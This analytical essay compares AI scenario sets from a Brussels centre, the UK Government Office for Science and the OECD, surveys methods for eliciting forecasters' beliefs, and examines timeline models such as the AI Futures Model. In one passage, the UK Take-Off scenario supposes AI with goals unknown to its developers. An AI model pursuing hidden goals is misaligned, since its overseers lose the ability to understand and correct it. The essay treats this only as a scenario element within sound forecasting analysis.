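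The four published removals reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The Centre then reduced these to ten draft stories by grouping similar combinations and discussing which ones a policymaker would most need to see. So most of the narrowing came from judgement about relevance, which is harder to check than a rule.

The Centre then consulted 20 outside experts from universities, government and civil society, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. It excluded people with direct ties to industry. Its drafts had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was just as plausible. The Centre therefore replaced the assumption with a branching point and wrote one ending for open conflict and another for a standoff.

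Each scenario begins with a list of its baseline assumptions. Plateau has four: more computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, AI agents keep losing track of long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest. Its endings depend on how a fictional company's huge training run turns out in 2027. In A Bright Winter, the run disappoints, funding dries up, and people get on with using the AI they have. In Decentralised Mayhem, it produces an agent that works reliably for much longer. A rival soon releases a comparable model openly, and hackers remove its safeguards.

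The split shows which assumption separates the two futures, but it also means that Decentralised Mayhem contradicts Plateau's baseline assumption about agents. Anyone testing a plan against "the Plateau scenario" should check which ending they have in mind.

The Centre assumes in every scenario that the growth rate of training compute (the computing power used to build a new model) will trend downward over time. It varies the size of the slowdown between scenarios and states the shared assumption only in an appendix.

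### The UK government: five stories on three trajectories

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also comes from a grid, which the Office built in 2023 for an earlier edition with input from more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other, cut the list to 13, and asked experts to vote for the five that were most diverse and informative. Its account of the method gives these counts but does not go through the 19 rejected combinations, so a reader has to take more of the process on trust.

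For 2026 the Office used six uncertainties and gave each a scale from 1 to 5: capability, distribution of and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and the Office wrote up five. It sorts them by how capable AI has become by 2030:

- Progress slows: Slow Burn, in which AI disrupts less than people expected, and Open Frontier, in which cheap, openly available models spread widely and so does misuse.
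- Progress continues: Augmented Growth, in which most workers keep a role, and Transformation Economy, in which many lose their jobs and the profits go abroad.
- Progress takes off: Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and has goals its developers don't know about.

The pairs of scenarios are the best feature of the set. Transformation Economy and Augmented Growth have similar technology, so they differ because of other assumptions. A department can compare them to see how much of its problem depends on capability and how much on adoption or cooperation.

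Take-Off has no such partner. The Office gives it the top score for capability and the bottom score for both security and cooperation. If a policy fails in that scenario, nobody can tell whether the speed of progress, the loss of control or the arms race caused the failure. The grid allows a partner scenario with equally fast progress and well-behaved systems, which would help to separate these causes.

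In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, the AI market has a correction in 2028, and AI writes nearly all code by 2030. A department that plans for slower AI with them is therefore also planning for a financial shock, and for a slowdown that is still some years away. But Slow Burn combines limited progress with continuing strategic competition over AI, a pairing close to the one the Brussels team thought implausible.

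Even the lowest score on the capability scale, 1, means systems much more capable than those of 2026, so no scenario has AI staying about where it is. Yet the Office lists "AI capabilities will continue to increase" among its key findings. That may well be right, but the scenarios can't support it, because the team built it into the scale.

The Office states two assumptions that hold across the set. It leaves out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. It also generally assumes that higher capability leads to higher adoption, though it acknowledges that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low. Users can add further assumptions. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high capability, which the Office had deliberately varied, and used only the three more advanced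 ones.

Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops for the 2026 edition, and 16 outsiders reviewed the work or gave advice. Most of the outsiders came from universities and research institutes, but they included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The Brussels team, by contrast, had excluded industry.

### The OECD: four speeds

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), varies only the pace of progress rather than using a grid. In its scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

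The OECD scenarios describe capability in detail, using nine indicators that cover abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and handling physical objects. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the scenarios for 2030, problem solving is at 2 if progress stalls, 3 if it slows, 4 if it continues and 5 if it accelerates. Physical manipulation reaches only 4 even if progress accelerates.

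Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolate the 50% time horizon. For software they start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months:

| Scenario | What happens to the doubling time | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Stays at seven months | 24 days |
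| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

A "day" in these figures means 24 hours of human work, not a working day. Eight doublings of 137 minutes come to about 585 hours, or 24 such days. That is three and a half months of work at the 167 hours per month that Kwa and colleagues used. The scenario's story describes tasks that take a person about a month, so it doesn't quite match the number.

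The accelerating case depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The choice of percentage therefore moves the date by as much as ten years, but most readers who remember "progress accelerates by 2030" will forget the assumption behind it.

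The starting point is already a problem. The paper appeared in February 2026, but its evidence runs only to October 2025. The Government Office for Science puts the software horizon for February 2026 at about 12 hours, three times the level at which the stalling scenario levels off. Even the accelerating curve takes more than a year to rise from 137 minutes to 12 hours. One reading on one kind of task doesn't rule out a plateau, but a plateau in software would now have to be higher than the one in the paper.

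The indicators have a similar problem. The baseline scores describe systems from late 2024, but the tables use them as the level for 2025. That amounts to assuming that no ability rose a full level in a year when, as the paper reports elsewhere, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The paper states that its main scenarios assume AI abilities keep improving at their present relative rates, and it relaxes that assumption in eight variants. In Forgetful AI, for instance, progress continues but systems remain bad at learning and remembering after release. In Digital-Only AI, robots fall behind. The variants are useful because planning for hospitals could require quite different scenarios from planning for law firms.

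A deeper weakness is that the scenarios are defined by pace, which is an outcome of other causes. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that progress could stall because the technology reaches its limits, because investors pull out, or because governments stop it, deliberately or by accident. The set has only one stalling scenario for all of these, though they would lead to very different worlds. For example, a government might restart progress with public money if investors had pulled out, but the same spending would be wasted if the technology had reached its limits. The paper partly makes up for this weakness by listing arguments for and against each scenario's plausibility, more systematically than either of the other sets does.

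The OECD team interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eight work at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

Some people contributed to more than one set. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also contributed to the Brussels scenarios and is among the outside experts thanked for help with the UK ones. The UK's Take-Off and the OECD's accelerating scenario describe robots' abilities in almost identical words. Agreement among these sets that robots will lag behind software is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if independent teams had written them.

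### The dispute over probabilities

None of the three scenario sets gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science treats them as out of scope, Hobbs and colleagues consider them too hard to estimate, and the Centre for Future Generations thought about adding them but decided not to.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving probabilities out of a scenario set. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk, where more data or a calculation can help, from deep uncertainty, where people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. Forecasters can observe only one history of AI development, so they can't count how often progress stalls across many. A figure of 15% would look like a measurement, and busy readers would plan for the scenario with the highest number and forget the others, although the set is meant to make them consider several.

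There are also technical objections to giving the scenarios probabilities. The UK scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the Office expects the real future to mix elements of all five, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. They also leave out anything the UK government might do, so each probability would be the chance of that future if the government does nothing, and a minister deciding what to do could easily misread it. Finally, detailed stories are so unlikely to come true exactly as written that putting a realistic probability beside each one might lead readers to ignore the whole set.

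One argument for giving probabilities is that spending decisions depend on them. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of losses, but only if AI takes off. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of take-off is above 5%. A minister who decides on those grounds whether to buy it is in effect judging whether the chance is above or below 5%. If experts don't estimate that chance, someone who knows less will do so, perhaps without noticing.

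Readers may also infer probabilities from the number of scenarios in a set. If they give each scenario equal weight, they will conclude from the UK set that take-off has a 20% chance and a stall has no chance, and from the OECD set that acceleration and a stall each have a 25% chance. No one at either organisation believes that the number of scenarios indicates how likely each outcome is.

Defenders of scenarios without probabilities argue that a planner can instead look for policies that work tolerably well in every scenario. This is sensible when such policies exist and are cheap. But the result depends on which scenarios are in the set, since adding one terrible enough scenario can make every affordable policy fail. Builders exclude such scenarios as implausible, which means they are applying a rough probability threshold that they haven't disclosed.

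Assigning probabilities to scenarios also makes a forecast testable. If a team says only that the future may contain elements of each scenario, hardly any outcome could count against that claim.

On balance, the objections apply mainly to assigning probabilities to whole stories. They are much weaker against assigning probabilities to the broad assumptions underneath, such as whether capability growth slows, continues or takes off by 2030. With careful definitions, those outcomes exclude one another and cover every case, and their probabilities don't shrink towards zero as the story gets longer. The LEAP panel's question about progress scenarios was a step towards this approach.

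The OECD's interviews came close to this too. The abilities the experts expected by 2030 matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, though every expert considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. Hobbs and colleagues could have asked each of the nine experts to divide 100 points among the four scenarios, then published all nine answers along with the experts' doubts.

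## Using scenarios to bring out what people believe

Few officials or executives could list the assumptions behind their view of AI, but most can say what they find wrong with a particular story about 2030. A facilitator can therefore use a finished set of scenarios to learn what people believe. Participants might divide 100% probability among the scenarios, look for the first event they can't accept, choose a policy under each scenario, or work backwards from an ending to its causes.

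### Dividing 100% among the scenarios

Each participant divides 100% among the scenarios according to how likely they think each one is. If an official gives 5% to a scenario in which AI advances rapidly and a colleague gives it 40%, they know that they disagree about the future, and they can find out why before they argue about the plan.

The arithmetic works only if the scenarios exclude one another and cover every possibility. The Government Office for Science's scenarios overlap, so a facilitator could ask about the three capability trajectories instead. Similarly, according to a meeting summary from the OECD (2025), its expert group discussed four mutually exclusive levels of capability, from a plateau to transformative advances, and planned to assess how likely each was.

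People also assign too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of cases under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without several of the main causes, such as ignition faults. With those causes included, "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but the group gave it only 14%. If scenario builders remove five of twelve combinations and add a "none of these" option, participants will probably assign that option less probability than they would have given the five combinations if they had been listed.

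### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid progress

The LEAP panel answered a question of this kind in its first wave, in summer 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give the full text of the three scenarios for the end of 2030. In outline:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI handles nearly all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
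| Research | Good literature reviews, rarely new solutions | Autonomous labs with human assistants make quick, incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Prize-winning novels, and the film adaptations too |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

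A capability counts only if a system can do the work about as reliably as a professional and costs no more than that person would earn in the same time. It doesn't matter whether anyone uses it.

LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, experts expected 28% to choose slow progress and 23% rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters expected 14% to choose rapid progress, and members of the public 26%. The institute will resolve the question in December 2030 by asking the panel, or another with a similar mix of specialists, which scenario best matches progress by then.

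These percentages are predicted vote shares, but some panelists seem to have given the chance of each scenario instead, so the average mixes the two. One panelist explained an answer with a forecast about AI itself, a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Another predicted that people's opinions would stay divided whatever the systems could do.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026 but asked for probabilities:

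| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The economists' 14% is well below the 23% from LEAP's experts. The gap may have little to do with the wording, because the surveys also had different respondents and dates.

The panelists' written reasons can reveal more than their percentages. Two of LEAP's panelists extended METR's time-horizon trend and reached nearly the same forecast, that AI would be able to do weeks or months of software work by around 2030. One considered this moderate progress, while the other gave it as a reason to expect rapid progress. They disagreed about how much a long time horizon matters, but a reader who saw only their percentages would have concluded that they disagreed about the speed of progress.

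Each scenario also combines many claims. One panelist expected rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics. If that happens, the result in 2030 will depend on how much panelists care about robots. The essay *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that even the slow scenario includes contested claims. For example, forecasters on Metaculus expected a general household robot only in mid-2032, though the Metaculus question sets some extra conditions. But in software, METR's 12-hour time horizon suggests that AI was already close to the slow scenario by February 2026. A panelist would have to choose "slow progress" whether they expected AI to stop improving tomorrow or the household robots to arrive on schedule.

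The public's 26% for rapid progress is odd, because the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of the comparisons that Murphy and colleagues made, and more in only 21%. For example, the median member of the public thought AI would score 50% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, while the median expert said 75%. Perhaps many people couldn't easily choose among the three scenarios, so they gave each a probability closer to a third. Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among the options they are offered. A facilitator could test this by splitting the rapid scenario in two for half the participants and checking whether its total probability rises.

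### Finding the event that breaks a story

Percentages show how much someone doubts a scenario. To find out which part they doubt, a facilitator can have them read it one event at a time and stop at the first event they can't believe. Take a story with five steps:

1. By 2027, AI completes software projects that take a person a month.
2. A leading company hands most of its research to AI.
3. The company's research goes three times as fast.
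4. No government steps in.
5. By 2030, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything.

A chip engineer might doubt step 3, because experiments need computing power no matter how quickly someone thinks of them. A minister might accept step 3 but doubt step 4. Both would give the ending a low probability, but evidence that AI was speeding up research would change the engineer's forecast much more than the minister's.

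One LEAP expert wrote that the "rapid progress scenario is unhinged" but didn't say where it fails. A roboticist on the panel more helpfully named sensors and communication delays as reasons to expect slow progress with robots.

The facilitator should then ask whether the ending could still come about without the disputed event. If it could, the participant has found a flaw in the story but not an assumption that the ending depends on. The facilitator should also ask the participant to suppose that the event happened and read on, since there may be a more important objection later.

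Some readers find every step of a scenario believable but still reject its ending. They can be right, because several steps that are each likely can be unlikely to all happen. Asking readers for a probability at every step reveals this doubt, while asking only where they stop believing the scenario would miss it.

### Choosing a policy under each scenario

In this procedure, participants accept each scenario for the sake of argument and say what they would do. If an official chooses the same policy in every scenario, her beliefs about AI progress don't matter for that decision. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, think investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines, while changes to workforce policy can respond to effects seen in the labour market.

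If an official's choice changes from one scenario to another, her plan depends on some assumption that differs between them. Pairs such as the UK's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios make it easier to tell which. If she chooses retraining in the first and income support in the second, she is probably reacting to job losses rather than to what AI can do.

Policy choices depend on values as well as beliefs, and Karger and colleagues tried to separate them. They asked respondents to predict how six policies would affect economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force, in general and if AI progress is rapid. They also asked which policies respondents supported. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. With both sets of answers, a researcher can check whether an economist who opposes the job guarantee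 expects it to fail or dislikes it for some other reason.

### Working backwards from an ending

Participants can also start with an outcome and explain how the world got there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the OECD scenario in which progress stalls. In 2030, AI systems quickly do tasks that would take people hours, but they are unreliable and still need detailed prompting and review. The report lists possible causes, including diminishing returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing power, a large drop in investment, and a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs.

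A participant who has to pick among these scenarios reveals what they think AI progress depends on. For example, someone who can imagine a stall only if investors leave is assuming that money can overcome the technical problems. Another participant might think that larger training runs will soon bring little benefit, and therefore that progress could stall even while investors keep spending.

Working backwards can also expose beliefs that don't fit together. Experts at the OECD meeting said that a plateau would probably imply a collapse in AI investment from current levels. Suppose a participant believes a plateau can't happen without such a collapse, and gives the plateau a 30% chance. To be consistent, they must give the collapse at least a 30% chance. If they give it only 10%, they have to change one of the two numbers or describe a plateau in which investment holds up.

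### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and choose policies as a scenario unfolds. RAND has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, originally about nuclear crises. In these, participants respond to a future crisis, then work backwards to decide what the government should do in the present.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises apply the idea to advanced AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants' recommendations varied with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they assumed. An official who pictures a very good office assistant arriving in ten years can plan to write legislation and train inspectors, while one who pictures a system arriving next year that can design weapons has to rely on the staff and legal powers the government already has.

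Anyone who collects only the participants' recommendations could mistake a disagreement about definitions or dates for one about policy. To avoid this, the facilitator can have participants write down their definition and expected date before playing. The group can then play again with one definition and date fixed for everyone. If their recommendations still differ, they must disagree about something else.

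Another exercise, Intelligence Rising, has teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and concludes that AI races are destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep robust, and cybersecurity was repeatedly crucial.

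These patterns are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The game's designers decided how quickly AI advances, how many resources safety work takes and how easily one team can steal from another, and players respond to those rules. If players race in nearly every game, they may believe that racing is sensible, or the rules may reward it. Facilitators could find out which by changing one rule, such as the resources needed for safety work, and seeing whether players behave differently.

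### How scenarios change judgement

Imagining events in detail can change the beliefs that a facilitator is trying to record. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new.

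Splitting an outcome into parts has a similar effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The three categories cover the same deaths, but naming specific causes brings more possibilities to mind. Detailed scenarios likewise bring to mind more ways the future could unfold.

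Philip Tetlock found the same problem with political forecasts. In experiments he reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), people judged possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. After working through detailed scenarios, they raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that the total exceeded one, even though only one outcome could happen. The effect was stronger among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, so a good record doesn't protect people from this mistake. Good forecasters may even be more prone to it, if they are good at seeing how each story could come true.

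Requiring probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't stop vivid stories from distorting them. Suppose an official starts with 60% for continued progress, 25% for a slowdown and 15% for take-off. She reads vivid stories about the last two and raises them to 45% and 35%, for a total of 140%. Scaling the three figures down to total 100% gives 43%, 32% and 25%. Take-off has still risen from 15% to 25% because she read a vivid story about it. Karger and colleagues checked that each respondent's scenario probabilities added up to one and contacted those whose answers failed this or other consistency checks. Such checks are worth doing, but they can't detect this kind of distortion.

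Studies of scenario planning, in which people use several scenarios to prepare decisions, are more encouraging. Paul Schoemaker (1993) had business students give ranges for uncertain quantities and found that working with scenarios made the ranges wider. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this is probably an improvement. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because the appeal of a plausible story helps to overcome overconfidence in a single forecast.

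In an experiment with about 250 participants, Meissner and Wulf (2013) compared scenario planning with more traditional planning tools. Scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. The experiment doesn't show that participants' probabilities became more accurate.

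Scenarios can also change the policies people prefer. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) asked transport specialists to judge long-range investments before and after working with scenarios. The specialists shifted towards investments that did well in the scenario they had just used. When they used several scenarios, they came to prefer more flexible investments.

Scenarios work well for reminding people that the future may differ from their central forecast, but for the same reason they are a poor measure of how likely a particular future is. A facilitator can reasonably use them to widen a range of estimates or find a weak plan, but should be wary of any probability people give just after hearing a gripping story.

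### Checking whether the belief was there before

A participant's answer to a scenario might reflect a belief they already had, a new belief they have good reason to hold, or only the effect of a vivid story. The facilitator can't tell which from the answer alone, so they have to plan comparisons in advance.

The simplest way to keep a scenario from distorting people's estimates is to ask for the estimates before anyone sees it. Suppose an official puts the probability of take-off at 10% beforehand and 30% afterwards. The 10% is the better record of what she already believed. If she explains that she hadn't known how much code AI now writes at leading companies, she has learned something relevant. If she can say only that the story felt convincing, the extra 20 percentage points deserve little weight.

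A facilitator can also randomly give half the group a detailed take-off story and the other half an equally detailed story about a slowdown, then ask everyone about both outcomes. If people are reporting settled beliefs, the two halves should give similar answers on average. A gap would show how much the stories changed people's answers. Because the method compares groups, it can't identify which individuals changed their minds, and with only ten people the gap may well be due to chance.

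Asking again a few weeks later, without the scenarios, helps show whether a change lasts. If the official is back at 12%, most of her 30% estimate came from the exercise. News might also have changed her mind in the meantime, so a comparison group that answers at the same times but never sees the scenarios is useful.

LEAP's repeated questions give some idea of how stable such answers are. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel assigned probabilities to different levels of AI's impact on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated an average level for each person and found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Among experts who answered both times, the mean rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. Most people's views therefore seem to have been fairly stable, but one level is a generous margin, since it separates a technology like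 credit cards (level 7) from one like electricity (level 8).

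## Reading the assumptions out of forecasting models

A quantitative model gives no date until every input has a value, so anyone who builds one has to write down the beliefs behind its forecast. A critic can then change one input, keep the rest fixed, and see how far the date moves.

### Three inputs and a formula

The simplest useful model extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches a target:

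time to target = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the required one. In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. If the automated coder requires an 80% horizon of one work-year, about 2,000 hours, and the horizon doubles every 4 months, the target is 10.4 doublings away, which takes about 42 months, until autumn 2029. If the requirement is three work-years and the doubling time is 5.5 months, the target is 12 doublings away, which takes about 66 months, until autumn 2031.

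Sensitivity analysis, in its basic form, means changing the inputs one at a time to see which of them matter most. Starting from the 42-month case:

| Input changed | Favourable value | Unfavourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 months: 31 months to target | 7 months: 73 months |
| Required horizon | One work-month: 27 months | Ten work-years: 55 months |
| Present horizon | 3 hours: 38 months | 45 minutes: 46 months |

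The longest required horizon in the table is 120 times the shortest, but it delays the forecast date by only 28 months. Increasing the doubling time from 3 months to 7 delays it by 42 months. A tenfold increase in the required horizon adds only 3.3 doublings, while a longer doubling time lengthens every doubling.

The present horizon affects the forecast date least here. Naam claims that horizons on real work are far shorter than on tests, but each halving of the present horizon delays the date by only 4 months. His further claim, that horizons on real work also grow more slowly, would delay it much more if true.

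The ranges in such a table are judgements too. Someone who suspects that no finite horizon is enough for the job would set no upper limit on the required horizon, so the formula might never give a date.

Making small changes to a model's inputs can also expose calculation errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, recommends this check to users of GATE, its economic model of AI, because the software that solves the model can go wrong for some input values. If a tiny change makes the result jump, it may well be an error.

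### Dividing up a revision

The 66-month case uses the inputs that Kokotajlo held before his revision of April 2026, and the 42-month case uses the inputs he held afterwards. Changing both inputs brings the target forward by 24 months. How many of those months come from each change depends on which one the analyst makes first:

| | Months due to doubling time | Months due to required horizon |
|---|---|---|
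| Change the doubling time first | 18.0 | 6.3 |
| Change the required horizon first | 15.6 | 8.7 |

Cutting the requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast 8.7 months earlier if each doubling takes 5.5 months, but only 6.3 months earlier if each takes 4. The 2.4-month difference comes from the two changes in combination. Analysts often average over the possible orders, which here attributes 16.8 months to the doubling time and 7.5 to the requirement. Averaging is a convention, but the doubling time accounts for well over half of the change in either order. A forecaster who attributes a revision mostly to one input should check that this holds whichever input changes first.

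### Running the formula backwards

The formula can also be used in reverse when a forecaster gives only a date. Suppose that in April 2026 someone expected the automated coder within 26 months and thought it required a horizon of one work-year. Reaching that horizon would take 10.4 doublings, which is one every 2.5 months on average. This person must therefore expect either a steady doubling time of about 2.5 months or faster-than-exponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. Steady four-month doublings would reach only 136 hours by then, less than one work-month.

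Twenty-six months after April 2026 is June 2028, which matches Kokotajlo's published median at the time, mid-2028. But with his own doubling time and requirement, the formula gives autumn 2029, so something else in his forecast must account for the difference of more than a year.

Faster-than-exponential growth could explain why Kokotajlo's date is earlier than a constant doubling time implies. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one work-year in just under 27 months. His full model allows for such growth and also lets AI speed up AI research. Because his median comes from a whole distribution of inputs, adjusted by judgement, the reverse calculation can't show how much each of these contributes. It does show that his doubling time and his requirement don't by themselves imply his date.

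### Biological anchors and the takeoff model

Earlier modellers had no time horizons to extrapolate, so they used computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post introducing the AI Futures Project's current model, traces the method to people such as the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010 from an estimate of the brain's operations per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

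Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. One anchor was the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for a billion seconds). Another was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, roughly 10^41 operations. Cotra gave each of several anchors a weight, projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median date of 2050. A reader who thought the evolutionary anchor absurd could set its weight to zero and get an earlier date.

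Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's way of setting the target but added a feedback loop. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the chips doubles effective compute. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over tasks, so the remaining tasks are automated sooner.

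The model forecast AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original inputs. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer figures. Nobody could update a survey answer this way, because the survey does not record the respondent's beliefs about computing power separately from the date.

### The AI Futures Model

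The AI Futures Project published its current model in December 2025 and put it on a website where visitors can change the inputs. The model has 33 of them, including the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers and the speed-up that AI already gives programmers. Some rest on data, and the authors describe the others as intuitive guesses. The model then repeats a cycle:

1. A leading company has human programmers, AI systems and computing power for experiments. As the AI systems improve, they take over more of the coding.
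2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company runs. Extra coding helps less and less if experiments are waiting for chips.
3. "Research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gets out of each one. Once an AI system has better taste than some of the human researchers, it replaces them.
4. The experiments, multiplied by taste, give the research effort, which makes the software more efficient.
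5. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, which produces more capable AI systems, and the cycle starts again.

The fourth step has a short equation behind it:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

Here S is the efficiency of the software, and β sets how much harder improvements become as the easy ideas run out. Suppose computing power stays fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to S^k because better AI has better research taste. The growth rate of S is proportional to S^(k − β). If k is larger than β by 0.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If k is smaller than β by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer, and progress slows unless the company gets more chips.

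Whether AI progress leads to an intelligence explosion or fizzles out therefore depends on a small difference between two numbers that nobody has measured well. The model's simulations include both outcomes. In some, AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months.

The model outputs dates for a series of milestones. The superhuman AI researcher comes after the automated coder. It has the taste of the best human researcher and makes humans unnecessary for AI research. Top-expert-dominating AI comes next, and is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The model runs many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that a forecaster chose, and the spread of results gives a probability for each date.

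The authors adjust these results before publishing them as their forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Copying all his settings will not reproduce his forecast, because he made this adjustment outside the model.

Comparing forecasters' inputs can be quicker than arguing about dates. In the comments on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader asked another forecaster for his median value of every adjustable parameter. The project's members publish their values. By August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo had set the rate at which AI's research taste improves to 3, and Lifland to 2.3.

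### Objections to the AI 2027 timelines model

The project's previous model, which accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. FutureSearch, the forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, explains in its *AI 2027* that it put less probability on an early arrival than the AI Futures team did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the year in the scenario's title was the one Kokotajlo thought most likely for the intelligence explosion, but his median had already slipped to 2028.

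In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Part of it criticized the model's faster-than-exponential option, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and an infinite number of doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at 40 months, slightly before steady four-month doublings would have reached one work-year.

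A forecast that uses the 10% curve depends mostly on that choice and hardly at all on what AI can do now. Starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours, the curve reaches one work-year in 27 months. Starting from one second, it takes 36 months, so a starting horizon thousands of times shorter delays the automated coder by less than a year. With steady doublings, the same difference would delay it by more than four years.

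titotal also argued that the project had given little reason for the 10%, that the curve fitted past results badly, and that a graph the team had circulated did not show the curve its model used. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up, but he continued to disagree about method.

The project argued, and repeated in December, that the curve should bend upwards because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point go to infinity. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will bend eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. The December model lets users choose an ordinary exponential or something slower, so a reader who sides with titotal can see what the date would be.

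Critics have also objected to the newer model's size. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33 and deliberately conservative assumptions. It leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, which drive the fastest results in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is still late 2032, so a forecast of very powerful AI in the early 2030s doesn't require either of those assumptions, though it does require computing power and algorithms to keep improving at current rates.

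The AI Futures Project made the largest correction itself. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, mostly because the project had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research before full automation. The project said this change mattered more than any new evidence. Newspaper readers could easily have thought that the delay came mainly from slower progress, because The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported it alongside Kokotajlo's view that things were "going somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

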